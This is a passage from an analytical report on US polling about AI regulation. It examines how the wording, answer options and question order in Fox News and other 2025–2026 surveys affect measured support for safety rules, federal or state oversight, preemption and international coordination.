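In *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981), the standard work on such effects, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found that adding a middle option typically drew another 10% to 20% of people to it. The table applies the seven-to-three split to Fox's urgency question, using different guesses for how many voters would have said "somewhat urgent".

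| Would have said "somewhat" | Extremely or very urgent | Not urgent |
|---|---|---|
| None (the published result) | 78% | 22% |
| 10% | 71% | 19% |
| 20% | 64% | 16% |
| 30% | 57% | 13% |

A majority would have chosen one of the top two answers even in the last row. But Fox could then have reported 57% or 87%, depending on whether it counted "somewhat urgent" as urgent. Leaving out the option probably also inflated the results for Iran and redistricting, which used the same scale, so it does not explain why AI scored higher.

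The order of the answers could also matter. Fox rotated the two statements in the question on priorities, but the topline shows no rotation for the urgency scale, so all voters presumably got "extremely" first. When AP-NORC (2026) asks whether the country is heading in the right direction, it gives half its sample the answers in reverse order. Reversing the order roughly cancels out any pull toward the first or last answer.

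Fox avoided a more serious problem, agreement bias, the tendency to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads. Schuman and Presser asked one group whether individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and about 60% agreed. When they asked a matching group the reverse, about 57% agreed. Fox did not ask anyone to agree or disagree with a statement about AI, and the words "if at all" in the urgency question made it easier to say no. Still, interviewers mentioned only the view that the matter was urgent, not the opposite view that the government might do better to wait until it understands the technology.

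### How firm the opinions are

Almost nobody answered "don't know" on AI, but interviewers did not offer that answer. When Schuman and Presser explicitly offered "no opinion", about a fifth of people typically switched to it. People will also give opinions on things they can't know about. In 1980 George Bishop and colleagues asked Cincinnati-area residents about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, and about a third took a position on it.

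Most voters have heard a good deal about AI, so their answers have some value, but their opinions are much firmer on the general direction of policy than on the details. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 adults, found that only 1% were unsure whether government had done too little about AI, while 33% were unsure whether federal or state government should take the lead.

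In the Fox poll, 78% said regulating AI was urgent, while Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, from September 2026, puts the share of voters who want government regulation of AI at nearly two-thirds. This is odd, because more people should want regulation than think it urgent. The wording may help to explain it, since Fox's question was about the general direction and left "regulation" undefined. The difference could also come from the sample or the date.

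Support also varies once pollsters name a policy. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favors binding rules, asked the same 1,007 likely voters eight versions of a question about federal oversight of advanced AI. Support ranged from 59%, for national-security testing of the most capable models, to 78%. A month earlier, ARI had found 77% support for such testing among Republicans, but it described the testing as a plan that Trump was considering. Republicans in the AI Policy Institute survey also liked security measures more than other voters did, so Trump's name may account for only part of the gap. Fox named no politician in its AI questions, which removes one source of bias.

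The AI Policy Institute's eight versions describe somewhat different policies, so they don't isolate the effect of wording. Each voter also saw all eight, and people who remember their earlier answers may try to stay consistent, which would make the differences look smaller. It would be better to show each version to a separate random group.

### Is the choice on priorities a fair one?

Fox's question on priorities included a downside for each option. Protecting public interests was listed with slower innovation, and promoting innovation with increased "risks to the public."

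There is a good case that the wording is fair. Opponents of AI rules say that rules slow innovation, and supporters say that unregulated AI puts people at risk, so Fox gave each side roughly the objection it faces in real life. Many polls mention only benefits, which lets voters approve of everything. Fox also rotated the statements so that neither side had the advantage of always coming first. The welfare-fraud question used the same format and split voters much more evenly.

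The wording is arguably unbalanced because the two statements name unequal downsides. Slower innovation is a delay, and most people would struggle to say what they would personally lose by it, whereas increased "risks to the public" are a harm that could affect the person answering. The word "public" also appears in both statements, first as something to protect and then as something to endanger. A voter could reject the second statement because it involves putting people at risk, without having any view on AI.

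A more balanced question might ask people to choose between "protecting the public from the risks of AI, even if it delays new medicines" and "speeding up new medicines, even if it increases some risks". Defenders of fast development would recognize their argument in that version. They could also object that the Fox question left out the race with China.

The AI Policy Institute survey shows how much the rejected option can matter in a forced choice. When the alternative to banning a local data center was allowing one with no AI-specific rules, 57% of voters chose the ban. When the alternative was a data center with mandatory safeguards, 38% chose the identically worded ban. Fox's 80% also partly reflects how little voters liked the statement about innovation. It would probably have been lower against a milder alternative, such as promoting innovation with basic safeguards.

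### What happens without "risks to the public"

Other pollsters, and Fox itself in December, asked about a similar trade-off without that phrase. Fox asked whether the top priority for US policy on AI development should be "rapid advancement to maintain a global lead ahead of China and other nations" or "careful development to address potential risks and effects within the United States". The first option mentioned a benefit of speed and no drawback, yet it got 19%, the same as innovation got in May. The December question was also slanted, though, because "careful" is a flattering word.

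*Trump and AI* (2026), a one-page set of results, reports the survey with the simplest wording. The survey asked 1,007 likely voters online, on September 15 and 16, what they prioritized most when it came to AI, and 76% chose safety, 12% innovation and 11% "not sure". Among Republicans, 73% chose safety and 18% innovation.

The document names neither a sponsor nor a pollster. Its layout and description of the sample closely match those of three others: the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026), the AI Policy Institute's *Generic Toplines* (2026), and Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025). All three groups campaign for tighter control of AI. The resemblance suggests that the same polling firm or software produced all four documents, but it doesn't show who paid for the September survey. A group that wanted to find high support for safety could have commissioned it, so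 the result deserves less weight than one from a pollster that publishes its methods and funding.

The table sets these results beside others from choices between two positions. The last column is the share who chose neither.

| Survey | More cautious option | Other option | Cautious | Other | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, May 2026 | Protect public interests, even if it slows innovation | Promote innovation, even if it increases risks to the public | 80% | 19% | Under 0.5% |
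| Fox News, December 2025 | Careful development to address risks at home | Rapid advancement to stay ahead of China and others | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | Safety | Innovation | 76% | 12% | 11% |
| Demand Progress, November 2025 | Required national safety standards | Developers decide for themselves | 78% | 6% | 15% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Mandatory safety and security standards | No regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
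| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Required review | Voluntary review | 65% | 22% | 13% |

The phrase "risks to the public" doesn't seem to have created Fox's majority, because the September survey found a similar one without it. Among people who picked a side, 86% chose safety in the September survey and 81% chose protection in Fox's. The campaign groups got even more lopsided results by making the other option no rules at all, a position few voters hold. The 65% for required review is more useful because the alternative was voluntary review, which officials were debating that spring.

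An explicit "not sure" option would have reduced the 80% who chose protection in Fox's poll, but probably not by enough to change which side won. In the AI Policy Institute's forced-choice questions, 13% to 21% of respondents took neither side. Even if 21% of the voters Fox polled had been unsure, and all of them would otherwise have chosen protection, protection would still have led 59% to 19%.

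Support for regulation faces a harder test when the question mentions falling behind China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports a survey of 2,702 registered voters from April 2026 by the polling firm Change Research. A majority wanted stricter AI rules even if that might mean losing the lead to China. More Republicans favored the rules than opposed them, though by a smaller margin than other voters. In Politico's *Poll* (2026), published in May, Trump voters who identify with his MAGA movement split 42% to 42% between safe AI and beating China with fewer safeguards.

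Voters who choose caution may still value innovation. Change Research found in March 2025 that most voters also wanted to maintain America's lead in AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about half of adults called promoting technological innovation highly important when AP-NORC had them rate it on its own. Fox's 80% therefore shows how many voters would put caution first if they had to choose, and the 19% is a poor guide to how many value innovation.

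### Concern about regulation

FIRE's January survey asked Americans about the government regulating "human-made expression that uses AI", such as a picture or video that someone makes with an AI tool. It found that 72% were at least somewhat concerned. This question is much narrower than one about AI regulation in general, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict Fox's. A person could worry about censorship of political videos and still want the government to test powerful models before their release.

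The 72% also includes people who were only "somewhat" concerned. The 35% who were very or extremely concerned are the fairer comparison with Fox's 78%. Concern also depended on the example. FIRE found 72% at least somewhat concerned that officials could use laws on AI-generated content to suppress criticism of themselves, but nearly half had little or no concern about the effect on comedians' parodies.

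FIRE's result does raise a risk that the Fox poll left out, that regulation might restrict speech. In the same survey, 92% of people said it was at least somewhat important to protect free speech when regulating AI. Almost everyone supports free speech in principle, so that figure is weak evidence of what they would think of any particular law. If Fox's question had given "even if it limits free speech" as the downside of protection, the result would probably have been much closer.

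### What voters had just been asked

An earlier question can change how people understand a later one. In a 1948 American experiment, fewer than 40% of people said the United States should let in reporters from communist countries when that question came first. More than 70% said so after being asked whether communist countries should let in American reporters, because that question had made the issue one of fairness.

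In May, interviewers asked about the war with Iran, Trump's summit with Xi, the value of college, the Supreme Court and redistricting before they asked about AI. The two summit questions could have made voters think about rivalry with China, which would have pushed answers toward innovation and made the 80% slightly too low. They could also have reminded voters that Trump had just discussed AI guardrails with Xi. The college questions might have led some people to think about young workers' prospects, and then about AI and jobs. These effects are guesswork, and the seven withheld questions directly before the AI block probably mattered more than anything asked earlier.

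The effect of question order within the AI block is easier to assess. The question about urgency came first, so no other AI question influenced it. Before choosing a priority, voters had answered four questions about how urgent regulation was and who should be responsible for it. Someone who had just called regulation extremely urgent might have felt inconsistent putting innovation first. But a large effect of this kind is unlikely, because the result was much the same in the September survey, where the safety question followed two questions about Trump's performance and none about regulation.

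A randomized experiment shows that what people have just read can change their views on AI policy. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) tested how 2,142 Americans responded to positive and negative messages about AI's environmental impact. Positive messages reduced support for regulation. Everyone answered the same questions, so the experiment did not measure the effect of wording. But the result suggests that some people have no settled view on AI rules and form one from whatever is on their minds.

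### Why the age groups changed places

In both Fox's December and May polls, 80% of voters favored caution, but the youngest and oldest voters moved in opposite directions. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported that in December, voters under 30 were more likely than those 65 and over to favor careful development. In May, the older group was much more cautious than the younger one.

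Chance can explain part of this. Balara gives no December percentages for either group, so the gap may have been only a point or two. If the age groups were about the same size as in May, the margin of error on the December gap was about 8 points. The two groups could easily have been equally cautious in the population, or the older one slightly more so.

Chance cannot explain the whole change. May's gap was 22 points in one direction, and December's was at least slightly in the other. The margin of error on the difference between the two gaps is the square root of the sum of their squared margins:

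√(9.3² + 8.1²) ≈ 12.3 points

A design effect of 1.3 would raise that to about 14 points, still well below 22. So even if the December reversal was partly chance, something else must explain why the older group's large lead in caution was missing from that poll.

The timing does not fit a change in opinion between the polls, such as older voters becoming more cautious because of the alarm over Mythos in April. In a Fox News poll in January 2026, three months before Anthropic announced Mythos, voters aged 65 and over were already more likely than those under 30 to say the use of AI was spreading "too fast". Young voters had not warmed to AI by the spring either. In an April Fox News poll, more of them said AI hurt than helped in every area listed, from job creation to their own lives.

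The mention of China is a better explanation. Fox's December and January questions, asked a month apart, were both about speed, but only the December question presented speed as a way to stay ahead of China. Some older voters who dislike fast development may accept it if the alternative is a Chinese lead. When Fox left China out, in January and May, the older group was more cautious than the younger one. One result from May fits this explanation less well, because older voters favored coordinating AI rules with other countries by 54% to 45%, while the under-30s were about evenly divided. The older group was therefore not obviously more nationalistic about AI.

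Question order may also have affected the answers. Two questions before the December choice, Fox asked whether AI would increase or decrease income inequality. Among voters under 30, 54% expected an increase, compared with 33% of those 65 and over. Young voters who had just predicted more inequality could then choose careful development to address AI's "effects within the United States". Fox's AI questions in May did not ask about inequality.

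A third possible explanation is the word "regulation", which appeared in the May question on priorities but not in the December choice. Young voters may be wary of AI without wanting the government to manage it. In December they leaned toward leaving oversight to the tech industry, while the over-65s leaned toward Congress. But if the word had caused the change, young voters should have been the more cautious group whenever pollsters left it out, and they weren't in January or June. In the June poll, the AI Policy Institute asked likely voters whether they were more concerned or more excited about AI. Concern rose with age, from 41% among those under 35 to 73% among those 65 and over.

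Other surveys show that the generations rank differently on different questions. In an NBC poll from March 2026, reported by The Washington Times (2026), AI had a net favorability of about minus 40 among people aged 18 to 34, and plus 2 among men over 50. Yet CBS News (2026), which interviewed adults in the same week as Fox's May poll, found younger people somewhat less likely than older ones to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, and suggested that they might know the technology better. Young people can dislike AI, use it often and worry less about some of its dangers, so their answers depend on which of these attitudes a question brings out.

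The evidence favors the mention of China as the explanation, but its effect can't be separated from that of the inequality question because both came in the same interview. Fox could test the effect of mentioning China by asking a random half of a sample the December question and the other half the same question without China.

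## Who do voters think should regulate AI?

Large majorities of voters in the May Fox News poll said every group on the list should have some or a great deal of responsibility for regulating AI: the tech industry (85%), the federal government (85%) and state governments (81%). Voters do have preferences about who regulates AI, but these appear only when a pollster makes them choose or describes a particular arrangement.

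### Rating three bodies or choosing one

Voters rated Congress, the states and companies separately, so a voter could give all three "a great deal" of responsibility without contradicting herself. She might want Congress to write the rules, her state to prosecute companies that break them, and the companies to test their own products. At least 51% of voters (85 + 85 + 81 − 200) gave all three a great deal or some responsibility. The true share is almost certainly higher, since that minimum assumes that nobody rejected more than one of them.

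The three differ more on the top answer, "a great deal," which 54% of voters chose for the tech industry, 51% for the federal government and 39% for the states. The first two are effectively tied, but the 12-point gap between the federal government and the states exceeds its margin of error, which is at most about 6 points however much the two sets of answers overlapped. Most voters want the states involved, but fewer want them in a leading role.

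In December 2025 Fox News asked voters whom they "trust most" to regulate AI and accepted only one answer. The tech industry got 28%, state governments 26%, Congress 24% and the president 11%, while another 11% said AI should not be regulated. Fox News reported "little agreement on who should regulate it", which fairly describes voters' first choices. However, two voters who wanted the same three bodies involved would appear to disagree if they named different ones.

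The December options listed Congress and the president separately. Together they got 35%, more than the tech industry or the states, and adding the states brings the total for federal or state government to 61%. The 35% may overstate support for federal regulation, since some people who chose Congress may have trusted the president least of all. The leading three options were too close to rank, because the margin of error on the gap between any two of them is about 4.5 points.

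In the May survey, 60% of voters had confidence in their own state government to detect and prevent welfare fraud, and 51% had confidence in the federal government to do so. Yet the same voters gave the federal government the larger role on AI. Because the subjects differ, the comparison only suggests that voters separate trust from responsibility, but it fits a common view that some problems are national even if state governments are better run.

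In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey from February and March 2026, 52% of respondents said the federal government should take the lead in regulating AI, 15% said the states should, and the rest were unsure. Democrats favored a federal lead by 57% to 15% and Republicans by 47% to 15%. This survey is better evidence than either Fox question on whether people prefer federal or state regulation, because respondents chose directly between the two and could say they were unsure.

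| Survey | Question | Tech industry | Federal government | States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, May 2026 | Should have a great deal or some responsibility (each rated) | 85% | 85% | 81% |
| Fox News, May 2026 | Should have a great deal of responsibility (each rated) | 54% | 51% | 39% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Trust most to regulate (one answer) | 28% | 35% (Congress 24%, president 11%) | 26% |
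| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | Should take the lead (one answer) | Not offered | 52% | 15% |

The tech industry's 54% is the hardest figure in the table to interpret. Voters may have meant that companies should write their own rules for AI, or only that companies have a duty to make their products safe. Interviewers never asked voters to choose between the industry and the government, though Balara writes as if they had chosen the industry when he says that slightly more voters say responsibility "should fall to the tech side".

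Other surveys suggest that most people had the duty in mind. In June, likely voters in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) preferred standards that the government sets and enforces to standards that companies write and check themselves, by 62% to 24%. The margin among Republicans was almost the same. Among Republican voters ARI surveyed in May, 71% wanted the law to require independent security testing of the most advanced systems, 17% preferred voluntary testing by the companies, and 12% wanted no testing standards.

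ARI also found that 82% of the Republicans it surveyed agreed that "Big Tech" companies should not be allowed to police themselves. That result deserves less weight because people tend to agree with survey statements, and few would defend anyone's right to police themselves. A minority of voters would still prefer that the industry regulate AI. In December, women and younger voters leaned toward the industry, while men preferred Congress.

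### Wanting rules from a government they doubt

Voters want the federal government to regulate AI but do not expect it to do the job well. In January, Fox News (2026) found that 63% lacked confidence in its ability to regulate AI properly, while 36% had a great deal of confidence or some. These figures had changed little since 2023. Most of Trump's MAGA supporters (57%), Republican men (55%) and very conservative voters (52%) were confident, but few other large groups had a confident majority.

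CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults on May 13–15 whether US government policy would make sure that people use AI in appropriate ways. The poll ended the day Fox's began. Only 6% said the policy certainly would and 26% said it probably would, while 47% said it probably would not and 20% said it certainly would not. Four in five Democrats doubted it would. Republicans were almost evenly divided, with 52% expecting the policy to work.

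Together with the Fox poll, these results suggest that many voters think the federal government should have at least some responsibility for regulating AI even though they lack confidence in it. If 85% hold the first view and 63% the second, at least 48% must hold both, provided that opinion did not shift much between January and May.

The two views are compatible, because Fox asked in May what the government should do, while CBS asked people to predict what it would do. People who doubt that the government will act may even demand action more strongly. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) gives some sign of this. It found that the doubters were especially likely to think AI would cost jobs, so they seem to have been worried rather than uninterested in what the government does.

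Party differences point the same way. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares how many adults in 2024 and 2026 had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. The overall figure rose only from 62% to 67%, but the parties changed places:

| Little or no confidence in | Party (with leaners) | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
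| The US government to regulate AI | Republicans | 70% | 61% |
| The US government to regulate AI | Democrats | 54% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | Republicans | 60% | 53% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | Democrats | 59% | 65% |

Biden was president in the first year and Trump in the second, so much of this "confidence in government" is probably confidence in whoever runs it. In a December 2025 survey by the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, 36% said they trusted the Trump administration a great deal or a fair amount to regulate AI in a way that protects the public. A month later, the same share told Fox they had confidence in "the federal government". The samples and wordings differ, so the exact match is luck, but the similar results suggest that naming the president makes little difference.

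Democrats are more eager for AI rules than Republicans, despite their lower trust. In the Annenberg survey of June and July, 80% of Democrats thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 58% of Republicans. A University of Maryland survey found that 79% of people, including 81% of Democrats and 84% of Republicans, wanted decision-making AI programs to pass a government test before use. Overall support had barely changed from 81% in 2024.

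Republicans have long been wary of regulation, but they seem to make an exception for AI. In November 2025, Demand Progress asked likely voters whether they worried more that the government would regulate too much or not enough. Republicans worried more about too much regulation of business in general, by 61% to 25%, but more about too little regulation of AI, by 62% to 24%. Demand Progress wants tighter rules, and it asked the AI question straight after two questions about technology companies, which may have made respondents more worried about too little regulation. That effect would have to be very large to explain the reversal.

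Most of the public distrusts AI companies as well as the government. In the Pew survey, 59% of adults had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, somewhat fewer than doubted the government. Later results were worse for the companies. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 74% of adults in September had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026) reports that voters in June saw Big Tech as a greater threat to the country than government. Shaw, one of the pollsters, cautioned in the same article that attitudes about AI regulation "remain fluid".

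Distrust is a practical problem for lawmakers because voters who support AI regulation may not support a particular regulator, especially one that answers to the president. A voter might support federal testing in a poll, then object when an administration she dislikes appoints the testers.

### The appeal of independent experts

Neither Fox question offered the option that people seem to like best. In October 2026, Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, asked Americans to pick the three entities they most trusted to regulate AI. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives these results:

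- Independent experts outside both government and the AI industry: 48%
- A new federal agency for AI, similar to the Food and Drug Administration: 33%
- AI companies: 21%
- An international organization, such as one run by the United Nations: 21%
- None of those listed: 17%

Even with three picks each, fewer than half of voters chose the experts. AI companies got 21%, compared with 28% for the tech industry in Fox's December poll, when voters had only one pick. More picks should have produced a higher figure. Opinion may have soured since December, and "AI companies" is a narrower term than "the tech industry", but the presence of a more attractive alternative in May probably mattered too. Some voters who chose the industry in December may have been avoiding politicians.

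*AI Governance*, by the AI policy nonprofit Fathom, also reports that people trust independent experts and nonprofits more than tech companies, federal agencies and elected officials to ensure that AI has guardrails. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% of adults supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it.

"Independent" is a flattering description, but respondents were not told who the experts would be, who would pay them or who would choose them. Experts also have no power to stop a company from releasing a model. Quinnipiac's question was about *requiring* companies to meet the standards, which in practice means a law and a government to enforce it. The 86% therefore supported a form of government action, with someone other than politicians setting the technical standards.

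Most people seem willing to give the government a role in regulating AI. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 89% of adults wanted independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80% wanted the federal government to have authority to block a risky one. In the same survey, 43% thought industry-drafted rules were designed mainly to benefit the companies, and 9% thought they were designed mainly to protect the public. ARI asked Republicans about a similar power, and 81% would let the federal government delay a new system's release if national security experts found that it posed a serious cyber or biological threat. That question assumes the experts have found a real threat, which removes the main reason to say no.

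Support is lower for a specific, existing office. The AI Policy Institute described CAISI, the Commerce Department unit that tests models by agreement with their developers, and asked whether Congress should make it permanent by law, giving an argument for each side. Although the agency is obscure, 64% of likely voters supported the idea, while 17% opposed it and 20% were unsure. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* reports on a large survey in which voters in political battlegrounds strongly favored creating a new agency.

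### Should Washington override the states?

The 52% in Annenberg's poll who want the federal government to lead on AI regulation don't necessarily support preemption, because the federal government can lead without stopping states from adding their own rules. Trump's December order against state AI laws went beyond federal leadership. Most pollsters who have asked about preemption were working for groups with a position on it, and in one week of November 2025 two of them published results that seem to be opposites.

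TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, surveyed 1,978 registered voters on November 22–24. TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025) asked which of two options they preferred, "even if neither is exactly right". A single national development policy for AI got 71%, and fifty states mandating their own policies got 29%. Voters could not choose "not sure" or both.

Two questions before making this choice, respondents had considered a statement that a single national standard would keep the United States globally competitive. They then answered twelve more items, most of which favored national rules or warned about state ones, often mentioning China or struggling start-ups. One item made the case for state action, in a single sentence. When TechNet repeated the original question, support for a national policy had risen four points to 75%, a small gain after so much one-sided material.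 Either most people's preferences were hard to change, or the questions before the first choice had already changed them.

The trade group TechNet's press release, *Large bipartisan majority of Americans* (2025), led with the 75%. It also reported that 68% of voters agreed that state and local authorities "should not set security standards" for AI. The questionnaire's statement was about "national security standards", which are much easier to deny to states. The statement also combined two claims, that states may lack the knowledge to find security weaknesses and that they should not set the standards, so voters could not agree with only the first.

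Demand Progress surveyed 2,257 likely voters on November 24 and 25. It described a bill in Congress that would prevent states from passing their own AI laws. Voters said by 52% to 35% that states should be allowed to pass them. Democrats agreed by 57% to 30% and Republicans by 47% to 41%.

A later question offered a choice closer to the one Congress faces. 53% of respondents preferred a federal minimum that states could add to, and 34% preferred a single national standard with no state additions. Republicans preferred the single standard by 46% to 38%. By then, though, respondents had read three questions that presented preemption as a Republican plan, which could have widened the gap between the parties. Only 1,529 people answered this question, about two thirds of the original sample. Republicans' views on this seem to be loosely held. When the next question described a federal standard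 with transparency requirements for major AI companies, they favored letting states add rules by 44% to 40%.

Much of the apparent conflict between the TechNet and Demand Progress surveys comes from voters who want a federal minimum that states can add to. TechNet asked respondents to choose between one national policy and fifty state policies, and these voters could reasonably have picked the national one. Demand Progress included their preferred option. In its survey, 87% chose an option that included a federal standard, so both surveys found a large majority for national rules, and the disagreement is about whether states may go beyond them.

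Other opponents of preemption have polled voters with questions worded to favor their side. Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, led a coalition against a proposed ban on state AI laws in 2025. Its *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reports that 70% of voters, including 68% of Republicans, said Congress should not prohibit state regulation because this could weaken protections for children. Because the wording included that reason, the result reflects the appeal of protecting children more than a settled view of federalism.

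The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, also opposes preemption. Its report on a survey of almost 6,200 people, *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026), found that 62% of voters thought states should be free to regulate the use of AI in businesses and at home. Toscano and Stone say they tried to word their questions neutrally, and this one is milder than the others, but it leaves out what should happen if Congress passes its own law.

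| Survey and sponsor's position | More room for states | Less room for states | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechNet, November 2025 (for a national standard) | Fifty state policies: 29% | Single national policy: 71% | Not offered |
| Demand Progress, November 2025 (against preemption) | States may make AI laws: 52% | States may not: 35% | 12% |
| Demand Progress, November 2025 (against preemption) | Federal minimum plus state rules: 53% | Single standard only: 34% | 13% |
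| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 (for binding rules) | States set their own rules: 20%; states may regulate until Congress acts: 50% | States may not regulate: 16% | 14% |

The AI Policy Institute's poll offered a middle option, that states should be allowed to regulate AI "until Congress passes federal legislation", and 50% of likely voters chose it. The institute's summary combines them with the voters who gave the other state-friendly answer and reports that 70% want states to keep some authority. The sum is correct, but voters who chose the middle option could be content for state power to end once Congress acts. Combining them instead with the 16% who would bar states from regulating now could also support a headline that two thirds of voters would accept federal rules in place of state ones.

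Voters clearly reject preempting state AI laws with nothing to replace them. Only 16% chose that option in the AI Policy Institute survey, including just 20% of Republicans. Voters also want some national standard. The evidence leans toward letting states go further than that standard, but it comes mainly from a sponsor that wanted that answer. The Fox result for states is consistent with these findings but adds little, because a voter who gave state governments "some" responsibility, the most common answer, could still support a federal law that overrides most state rules except those on child safety.

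Voters agreed more on who in Washington should decide. In TechNet's survey, 49% said Congress should make the decision on AI laws and 17% said the president, who was then preparing to act by executive order.

### Working with other countries

Voters were almost evenly split on whether the United States should coordinate its AI regulations with other countries (51%) or act independently (49%). Six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate, six in ten Republicans wanted to act independently, and independents split 50-50.

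A week earlier, ARI found that 77% of Republican voters supported an international agreement on AI, 47% of them strongly. Only 9% were opposed, and 14% were unsure. ARI's question had little in common with Fox's, so the two results don't show that Republicans changed their minds or contradicted themselves.

ARI's question first described Trump sitting across the table from China and forcing it to accept American rules on AI. The rules would keep terrorists from using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons and would never let AI control nuclear weapons. America, "not China", would set the global standard. ARI then asked whether voters supported Trump negotiating "this kind of agreement".

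Almost every part of this description makes it easier for a Republican to say yes. The negotiator is a president most of them support. ARI lists several benefits and no drawbacks, and the deal is sure to succeed because China gives way. Most importantly, the United States does not have to change any of its own rules. Coordination normally means that each country accepts some limit on what it does alone, but in the deal ARI described, only China would. A Republican who told Fox that the country should act independently could support that deal without contradiction, because the United States would still be acting independently and others would follow.

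The answer options also mattered. In the Fox poll, a voter who rejected coordination could choose to "act independently", which many Americans would regard as a virtue. ARI's respondents could only support the proposal, oppose it or say they were not sure, and opposing it meant rejecting a ban on AI-controlled nuclear weapons.

The AI Policy Institute's June question lies between the two. It did not mention Trump, and it compared shared safety standards for the most advanced AI to agreements on nuclear technology and aviation. Voters read that dangers such as cyberattacks cross borders and that working with allies would stop companies from moving to countries with weaker rules. They also read that agreements could constrain American developers and give foreign governments influence over them while China remained unrestricted. Among likely voters, 55% were in favor and 26% were against.

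| Survey | What voters considered | Republicans for | Republicans against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, May 2026 | Coordinating AI regulations or acting independently | About 40% | About 60% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Shared safety standards with other countries, with arguments on both sides | 49% | 33% |
| ARI, May 2026 | Trump making China accept American rules | 77% | 9% |

Among Republicans who took a side in the AI Policy Institute survey, 60% supported shared standards, roughly the reverse of the Fox result. The "not sure" option cannot explain the difference. The survey's narrower subject probably explains part of it, since "AI regulations" could include rules on speech or hiring that a Republican would not want to share with Europe, while safety standards for the most powerful models sound more like arms control. The comparison with aviation probably also raised support,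 because people rarely think of flight safety as a loss of sovereignty. The question also followed a long series of others about the dangers of AI, which may have influenced the answers.

Naming Trump and promising an American victory may account for much of the further rise from 49% to 77%, though the two surveys differ in too many ways to measure the effect. ARI's result is good evidence that Republicans would back an AI deal with China if Trump negotiated it and presented it as a win, but poor evidence that they want international coordination in general. Few people of any party seem to want an international body to regulate AI. In Navigator's October survey, only 21% chose an international body, even though everyone had three picks.

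## Do other polls, before and since, agree?

Most other pollsters have also found that a majority of Americans want the government to do more about AI. Their majorities are usually smaller than Fox's 78%, and in one June survey only 45% of registered voters thought there was too little regulation. The surveys compared here asked similar questions, such as whether the government has done enough, but none repeated Fox's question about urgency. The different wordings account for part of the difference in results.

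### Fox's own trend

Fox does not seem to have asked the urgency question again, so the 78% comes from a single poll. Fox News reported no new result for it in its story on the June poll. The network's summaries of two later stories, *Cool your servers! Voters reject data centers* (Balara, 2026) and *Voters question whether AI’s promise outweighs its risks* (Balara, 2026), are about data centers. In the September story, 71% of voters opposed AI data centers in their own area, but 52% favored building them in remote places.

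Fox News (2026) has a longer record on concern, having asked voters three times how concerned they are about "artificial intelligence technology", on the same scale it used for urgency.

| Interviews | Extremely concerned | Very concerned | Total concerned | Not concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 25% | 31% | 56% | 42% |
| December 2025 | 32% | 31% | 63% | 37% |
| March 2026 | 31% | 34% | 66% | 34% |

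The ten-point rise since 2023 is too large to be due to chance. Fox asked only half its 2023 sample the question, so the margin of error on the change is about 5 points, or 6 with a design effect of 1.3. The three-point rise over the winter is within its margin of error of about 4 points, and the share who were extremely concerned did not rise. The polls show that voters were more worried in early 2026 than in 2023, but not that their worry was still growing.

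Fox also changed its method between those dates. In 2023 it interviewed everyone by telephone, while about a quarter of the March 2026 sample answered online. If people express less concern online, the true rise would be slightly larger than ten points.

According to Fox News, concern rose among all groups, and most among women, voters without a college degree, Democrats and liberals. The March interviews ended about two weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos, so two thirds of voters were worried about AI before that spring's alarm over hacking.

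The March poll also gives a fairer comparison between AI and an Iranian nuclear bomb than the May poll does, because Fox asked how concerned voters were about each. In March, 66% were concerned about AI and 66% about the bomb, though more were *extremely* concerned about the bomb (41%) than about AI (31%). AI's large lead in May probably came partly from the question about urgency and partly from a ten-point fall in concern about Iran.

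Two Fox results from before May agree with the concern figures. In January, 60% of voters said the use of AI was moving too quickly, about 30% said the pace was right and 6% said it was too slow. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reported that in April, 54% had an unfavorable opinion of AI and 43% a favorable one. Voters were most negative about privacy, which 63% thought AI hurt and 13% thought it helped. The country's ability to compete with others was the only area where more voters thought AI helped (38%) than hurt (32%).

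The June poll fits this pattern less well. The share of voters who used AI every day had risen from 11% to 18% in a year. When voters described their feelings about AI, 10% called it frightening or dangerous, down from 16% in 2023, and 14% called it innovative or helpful, up from 7%.

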